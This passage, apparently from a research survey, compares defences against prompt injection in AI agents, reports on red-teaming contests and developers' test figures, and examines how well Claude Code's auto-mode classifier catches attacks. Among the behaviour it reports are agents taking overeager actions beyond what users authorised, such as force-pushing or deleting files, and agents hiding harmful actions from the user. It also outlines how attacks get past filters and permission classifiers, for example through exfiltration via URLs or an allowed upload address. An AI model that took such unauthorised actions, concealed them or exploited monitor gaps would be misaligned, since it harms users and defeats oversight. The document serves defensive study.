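Progent barely helped and prevented a fifth of the ordinary work. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, it blocked only 6% to 8% of agents' harmful calls. The isolator, a semantic control, did much better with almost no loss of ordinary work. DRIFT adds a plan and checklist to the isolator, but these gave no further protection. ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports an action, did better than Progent but worse than the isolator.

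The isolator was also weaker against some kinds of attack than others. It cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what to do, but attacks that misreported a fact succeeded 12.1% of the time, and those that misread a figure in the record 9.5%. Rewording the attacks to get past a separate detector did not change this pattern.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because its policies, which the researchers wrote for this test, accepted an amount or a recipient only from a trusted field. A deterministic rule can thus catch an inflated refund if it checks where the amount came from. However, the agent finished only 13.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each important value should come only from a source with the authority to set it. ROPE works on a similar principle and reduces task completion far less on other benchmarks, but the researchers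 did not include it in this test.

Nobody tuned these attacks against the defences in the table, so the figures are not worst cases. An attacker who adapted to the isolator might do considerably better.

### What can be compared

The studies differ in almost everything that affects an attack success rate.

| Study | Models attacked | What the attacker could use | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
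| Nasr and colleagues | Different for each defence | Up to full access, with no fixed budget | Different for each defence |
| Jia and colleagues | Mostly small open models | Model weights for the optimised attacks | The model does the injected text task, or a detector misses it |
| *AutoDojo* | Five models, mostly small or fast versions | A count of successes over six rounds | The agent achieves the attacker's goal |
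| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge of Progent and one template | The agent achieves the attacker's goal |
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5 | The agent's replies and tool calls, or weights | The agent achieves the attacker's goal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks written in advance to fit the task | The agent makes one specified wrong decision |

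Nasr and colleagues got past Protect AI's filter more than 90% of the time, while the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded against it in 15.4% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used different agents, budgets and feedback, so neither figure is the filter's true failure rate. For the same reason, the gap between the 90% figures for filters and the figures below 11% for Progent and ROPE does not measure the advantage of deterministic controls. None of these studies tested a policy-based system against attackers as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues.

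Comparisons within one study are safer, because every defence runs on the same models and tasks. In *AutoDojo*, where most attacks tried to add an action or redirect one, Progent let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard let through 28.0%. On the Amazon benchmark, where the attacks corrupted an action the user had asked for, Progent let through 15.4% and DRIFT's isolator 6.6%. Which kind of control worked better depended on whether the attacker needed the agent to do something the policy forbade.

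## Human attackers, developers' tests and product incidents

Three large competitions have offered the public prizes for attacking AI agents. Entrants adapt their attacks as real attackers would, but the organisers decide what entrants know, what counts as success and what earns a prize. These choices can greatly change the success rate.

### Attacking a defended email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised mostly by Microsoft researchers. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested. In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions between December 2024 and February 2025.

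The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or on Phi-3, a small open model. It had one of four defences, or all of them together. The defences were Spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter, a model judge, and TaskTracker, which compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails to detect a change of task. Entrants knew which defence they faced. They could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which steps of each attack had worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

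About 3,000 submissions succeeded, less than 1% of the total. Emails that escaped detection were also less persuasive. The assistant called the email tool for 4% of them, compared with 19% of the emails that a defence caught.

The first column of figures in the table below covers the level where GPT-4o-mini was the assistant and the attacker also had to steal a number from another email. The second averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The third comes from a later replay of 25,323 emails that had triggered the tool.

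| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Attacks detected in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | – | – |

The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks, but nearly a third of the teams beat it. This was possible because teams could keep trying until something worked, and because many of the replayed emails were written to get past other defences. The share of teams that succeed is more useful than the detection rate to a company facing persistent attackers. The judge still made attacks take much more work on average, but teams differed greatly.

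For the second phase, in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. None of the 90,916 submissions beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed at least six things at once, so they cannot tell which change mattered. They also set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but several detectors together could flag more than that.

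Prompt Shields did worst, and Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate its weakness because it sells the product. An updated version detected only 48.7% of the second-phase attacks, while the judge detected 96.5%.

The emails also worked on models that had done well in earlier tests. Of the attacks replayed against GPT-5, set to reason at length, 22.8% succeeded, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks. But every attack in the competition had much the same goal, so the results may not carry over to agents that do other work.

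### Competitions run by Gray Swan

The security company Gray Swan held a larger contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. Entrants got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the contest added no defences outside the models.

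The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7%. The higher rate is successes divided by user sessions, and a session can probably include several attempts. By that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. Rewarding volume encourages entrants to reuse an attack that already works, which raises the success rate. By the time later models were added, entrants had also learned what works, and the organisers suspect that this inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3. Automated judges made the first decision on each attack, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly counted an attack as a success, so the remaining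 errors probably raise the rate too.

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attempt to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and not reveal it in its final reply to the user.

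Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also include beginners' failed experiments, and a skilled attacker would succeed more often. A few people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes.

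The concealment requirement also lowers the rates, because it excludes cases where the agent carried out the harmful action but mentioned it to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those counted. The excluded cases can still harm the user, who loses the same money to a thief whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% also looks less reassuring by scenario, since at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. The attacks that beat it were unusually strong. When the researchers tried 44 of them on the other models, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

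Gray Swan has repeated this contest several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software around the model in a real product. The bounty should give better evidence about deployed controls than contests that mainly test models.

### What repeated attempts reveal

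Gray Swan built a benchmark from the strongest attacks in its 2025 contest, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63.0% with a hundred.

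If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The result for ten is close to the measured one, but the result for a hundred is far too high. Some scenarios must be much harder than others, or the attacks must be so similar that a model which resists one tends to resist the rest.

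All three figures fit a simple split in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other splits would fit too, and no real scenario is likely to be perfectly safe. But the example shows how an average can understate the danger in vulnerable scenarios, where at least one of a hundred attempts almost always succeeds, and overstate it in safer ones.

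These figures are for a mixture of tool-using tasks. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that revises its attacks after each failure. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with no safeguards beyond the model's own training. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of cases when it had 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse, at 17.7% and 70.0% even with extended thinking.

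### Developers' figures in 2026

Anthropic tests some agents both with and without its product safeguards. For its browser extension, the safeguards include extra instructions in the system prompt and a classifier that looks for injections. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, and those for the two later models come from VentureBeat's reporting.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
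|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 1 | 0.71% | 0.32% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 200 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100, each counted separately | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with thinking | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The safeguards helped in every row, but a persistent attacker still succeeded against Opus 4.6 in more than half of the computer-use cases. The browser row looks better partly because Anthropic used a different measure there, the share of individual attacks that worked. The share of web environments in which at least one of 100 attacks worked could be much higher.

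The 200-attempt results for computer use are also less precise than they appear. They are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded from four to two for Opus 4.5, and from eleven to eight for Opus 4.6. For Sonnet 4.5, Shade's success rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with the safeguards on, which would be a difference of one scenario.

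Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which let no computer-use attack through in 200 attempts, but the two results may not show which model is safer. After Opus 4.5's perfect score, Anthropic promised to develop stronger attacks, and it may have done so before testing Opus 4.6.

The latest results are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark of indirect injections, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. VentureBeat reports a rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, also in 129 browser environments. The fall from 31% to zero measures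 an improvement in the model only if Anthropic tested both models with the same attacks and safeguards.

In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves. This also matters for CaMeL and FIDES, which trust everything in the user's request.

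TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates in OpenAI's tests were low when an attacker addressed the model directly and higher when the attack came through tools or outside content. A single score combining the two would hide the higher rate, which is more relevant to agents.

### OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that input filters usually miss fully developed social-engineering attacks. In testing, an office email worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time by claiming that the assistant already had authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might contain information about a new employee process. Open requests of this kind also did badly in *AutoDojo*. The 50% figure covers one email with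 one request, so it is not a general success rate for attacks on ChatGPT.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. The comparison supports fixed limits on what an agent can do, even when its judgment is good.

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees are attempts to make ChatGPT send private information from a conversation to someone else. OpenAI says most of them fail because the model refuses. Safe Url is meant to handle the rest by asking the user to confirm the transfer or by blocking it. It covers links the agent opens in the Atlas browser and in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. After blocking a link, it tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

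Stolen information can be part of a link's web address, as in the image leak that Microsoft blocked, and the attacker's server receives it as soon as the agent requests the page. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to block this by stopping agents from automatically opening any address that is not already in a public index. An address that was public before the conversation began cannot contain a secret from it. The check works even when the model has been fooled, though an attacker with many public pages could still learn something from which one the agent opens. It also doesn't prevent harmful actions that send no data through a link, such as paying the wrong person.

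OpenAI also trains a model to attack its own agents. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and that OpenAI still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem, because nobody has set clear limits on what the agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

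### Incidents and selective disclosure

Product incidents test the whole system, including parts that a benchmark leaves out. The 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Abdelnabi and colleagues cite as a reason for studying email, got past both a classifier and an allowlist.

A case like this proves that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The number of incidents a company knows about is roughly *N* × *r* × *d*, where *N* is the number of attacks its agents face, *r* is the share that succeed and *d* is the share of successes that somebody notices. If a company knows of 20 incidents, its agents might have faced 1,000 attacks, with a 2% success rate and every success noticed. Or they might have faced a million, with a 0.02% success rate and one success in ten noticed. The success rate is a hundred times lower in the second case, although the number of known incidents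 is the same.

Companies rarely know *N*, and *d* may be low. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues produced thousands of attacks in which the agent did something harmful and then gave the user an innocent-looking reply. Few users would report such an attack, because few would read the full log of tool calls. OpenAI's statement that most attacks fail has the same limitation, since it covers only the attacks OpenAI knows about.

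In developers' tests, the number of attempts is known, but developers choose which results to publish. VentureBeat praises Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 for separating the results by type of agent, which it says other developers do not do. This openness can make a company look worse than a competitor that publishes one favourable average or nothing at all. Summaries for customers can also omit the qualifications in a detailed report. The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 but omits the exception, which appears in the system card.

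Changes to the tests make progress harder to follow. Anthropic has replaced Gray Swan's older benchmark with the newer one because, according to TechFeed, Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The older benchmark allowed up to 100 attempts, while the newer results cover up to 15. Opus 4.5's 63.0% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure the improvement.

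Gray Swan also gives each developer the contest attacks that were aimed at its own models. Developers can train new models on these attacks, which protects users from them. However, a better score on similar attacks may then partly reflect that training, much as AgentTrust's rules scored well on the cases Yang had used to write them. A new contest partly avoids this problem because people can invent attacks that the model has not seen, provided the prizes are large enough to attract skilled attackers.

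## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on a developer's own machine, where it can edit files, run shell commands and reach the network. It originally asked the user before most of these actions. In auto mode, an action judge approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) notes that by late September, version 2.1.283 had made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions, including runs with no person present, which start in the older mode, now called Manual.

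### Approval fatigue

Anthropic built auto mode because users pay less attention to permission prompts the more of them they see. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. But users approve some kinds of request less often, and they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

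Many users also avoided some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without auto mode, those sessions have almost no checks.

### What happens to a tool call

Auto mode checks each call against fixed rules before using the classifier. Code blocks any call that matches a deny rule set by the user or the organisation. Most allow rules approve matching calls, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Code then approves read-only actions and also edits to files in the project, because developers can review edits through version control. Edits to a few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings,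 still go to the classifier, as do most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

One group of dangerous commands normally skips the classifier for the opposite reason. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when code detects an attempt to delete the whole disk or the user's home directory with `rm`, Claude Code asks the person at the terminal for approval and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic has kept this fixed rule for the kind of threat that the AgentTrust study calls lexical, but warns that the rule can miss some forms of the command.

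The classifier is a general-purpose model with a long prompt. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5 by default. The prompt lists what to block, what to exempt and which repositories and services to trust. In the first stage, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the call, the same model processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. The second stage runs only on flagged calls, so it can clear a false alarm but cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

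The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not read tool results, which may contain an attacker's text, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. Anthropic also tested a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

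A separate input filter, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. It leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning with an instruction to return to the user's request. An injection therefore succeeds only if it steers the agent despite any warning and the classifier, which does not receive the injected text, accepts the resulting tool call.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, runs with no user present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action now fails but the agent keeps working, so it can keep trying.

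Auto mode is not a reference monitor, because many calls never reach the classifier. In an optional setting called Code Mode, for example, the classifier reviews the agent's program once, before it runs, but not the tool calls the program makes.

### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic's March figures show what the second stage gains and what it costs.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked, 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, 52 real actions | Data theft missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
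|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees. If 0.4% of calls are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 100 calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. Most users could tolerate that, since the agent usually needs only one retry after a block.

The 17% miss rate matters more for safety. An "overeager" action is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches when asked to clean up old ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, it sometimes treated "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

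Anthropic does not give the number of misses, but nine out of 52 (17.3%) is the closest match to the published rate. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that count is 8.2% to 30.3%, so the true rate could be half the published figure or nearly double it. The count of nine is an inference, and Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to any whole number out of 52. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

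### Requests that do not state their limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but left open what Claude could touch or how much risk it could take. Claude made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

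Part of the problem was that the classifier did not check every change. Claude made 93 of the changes by editing project files, and those edits skip the classifier. This did the most harm in file-cleanup tasks, where 92.9% of unauthorised changes got through. In those tasks, Claude often edited the underlying records because the expected command was unavailable. Version control can restore an edited file, but it cannot undo the effects the edit has already had elsewhere. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

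A retest in November used the same benchmark with a newer version of Claude Code. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. It was only slightly more likely to block an unauthorised action (46%) than an authorised one (37%). Its verdicts also varied when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 unauthorised actions, with 10 missed in one round and 16 in another.

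Better judgment might not have helped the classifier much, because it lacked the rule it was supposed to apply. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Across Claude Code and two rival products, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. These are best-case figures, because the added limits came from the answer key.

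The added limits also helped the three products' agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 complete reruns. Replacing Claude Code's judge with the stronger Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused every request to reason about a flagged action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

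However, Anthropic cannot attribute all the misses to vague requests, because its classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. For example, Anthropic says auto mode should block an agent that is told "cancel my job", guesses which job the user means and tries to delete it.

Withholding tool results also makes unauthorised job cancellations harder to detect. The command often contains only an identifier, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge such actions with the rules fully stated. The models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

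Even a command that exactly matches the request can do something the user did not expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked Claude to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, ran each command in a sandbox first and showed the approver a short report of the effects. CAPER blocked both commands. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

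### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

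Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from auto mode's 937 to 943. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so people also tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The study also used commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a long list of things to block. It provides little evidence about how well a careful engineer would review a subtle change to a system they know well. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

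Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work. It also covers only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for minor problems, a smaller share of them would show serious harm even if such harm were equally common in both modes.

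### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to the unseen attacks, but Apollo did not design them in response to the improved classifier.

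Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded in 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with a similar reviewer. If all 720 attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or 0.4%. But a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, and if only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%.

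Auto mode had few successful attacks to prevent in this test. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in only 0.09% of attempts on average, or about two in 2,160. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode.

A different test, in the system card for Opus 5, is more informative about auto mode because the undefended models were often vulnerable. Professional red-teamers' attacks ran ten times in each of 129 browser environments. Anthropic reports these results with extended thinking on:

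| Model | Environments breached without safeguards | Environments breached with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |

The rate fell from about 31% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards to zero for Opus 5 with auto mode, so the drop reflects both the newer model and auto mode. Auto mode alone reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, and switching to Opus 5 without safeguards reduced it to 3.70%. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Auto mode ran with both the probe and the classifier on, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

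Auto mode is more vulnerable when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's input contained the instruction to make it. In an internal exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an employee was tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks actions against the user's request finds no mismatch in such a case. Anthropic has since added "hard deny" rules that a user's approval cannot override, including one against sending secrets outside, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under a rule.

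Later in August, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Johann Rehberger had got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. He tried three variants five times each. By his account, Anthropic replied that the system was working as designed, that auto mode is meant for convenience, and that its "best-effort" classifier does not guarantee security. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

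### How the figures fit together

Across the tests below, auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real calls | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – |
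| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, changes the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The classifier performs well when the danger is visible in the command, but poorly when the danger depends on information it lacks, such as who owns a file. The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Most of an employee's calls look nothing like an attack, but the authorised actions in the ambiguous tests were deletions and cancellations much like the forbidden ones.

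The zero in the Trajectory Labs test reflects both the agent and the safeguards, because an attack has to get past both to succeed. If the agent obeys a share *h* of attacks and the safeguards miss a share *m* of the resulting actions, the attack success rate is *h* × *m*. With *h* at 0.09%, safeguards that missed half of the harmful actions would let through only about one attack in 2,160. So a low success rate in that test is compatible with a 17% miss rate for overeager actions, which the agent has already decided to take.

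The baselines also differ: the 89% looks good compared with testers who approved nearly everything, and the 17% compared with no checks at all. Nobody tested people on the ambiguous requests, so we can't tell from the 81% whether auto mode handles them better or worse than a person would. A developer who knows which files are theirs has information the classifier lacks, but may still approve a deletion without reading the request.

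Rehberger aimed his attacks at Claude Code in auto mode, whereas the Trajectory Labs attacks were tuned on another model. His 15 runs are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the zero in 720 does not hold for every attacker.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach, regardless of who approved it. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that lets commands write inside the project and denies them network access by default. Anthropic found that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic says limits on both file and network access are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out private keys, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox. It describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Willison and Rehberger also advise running agents in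 a sandbox with restricted network access.

Sandboxes have the usual limits of fixed rules. A command in Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the project it is working on, and the sandbox has no way to check whether the user wanted that. Network allowlists can also permit too much. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Cowork upload a user's documents through that permitted address to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with another deterministic check, which rejects any request that does not carry the session's own credentials.

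Anthropic warns that the sandbox constrains only shell commands, so it is not enough by itself for unattended work. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The classifier's default is safer because an action that gets no verdict does not run.

Anthropic has connected the classifier and the sandbox more closely. The agent now lists the network addresses that a sandboxed command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and the sandbox opens only the approved addresses, and only for that command. Code enforces this limit exactly, but the classifier sets it, much as a model writes the policy in Progent or Sapien. Since late August, Anthropic has also told the classifier to block requests for the host machine's credentials and connections to neighbouring containers, and has begun moving reviews from the user's machine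 to its own servers.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports how some customers combine auto mode with other controls. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands and leave other decisions to the classifier. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a denial. One engineer there switches auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand.
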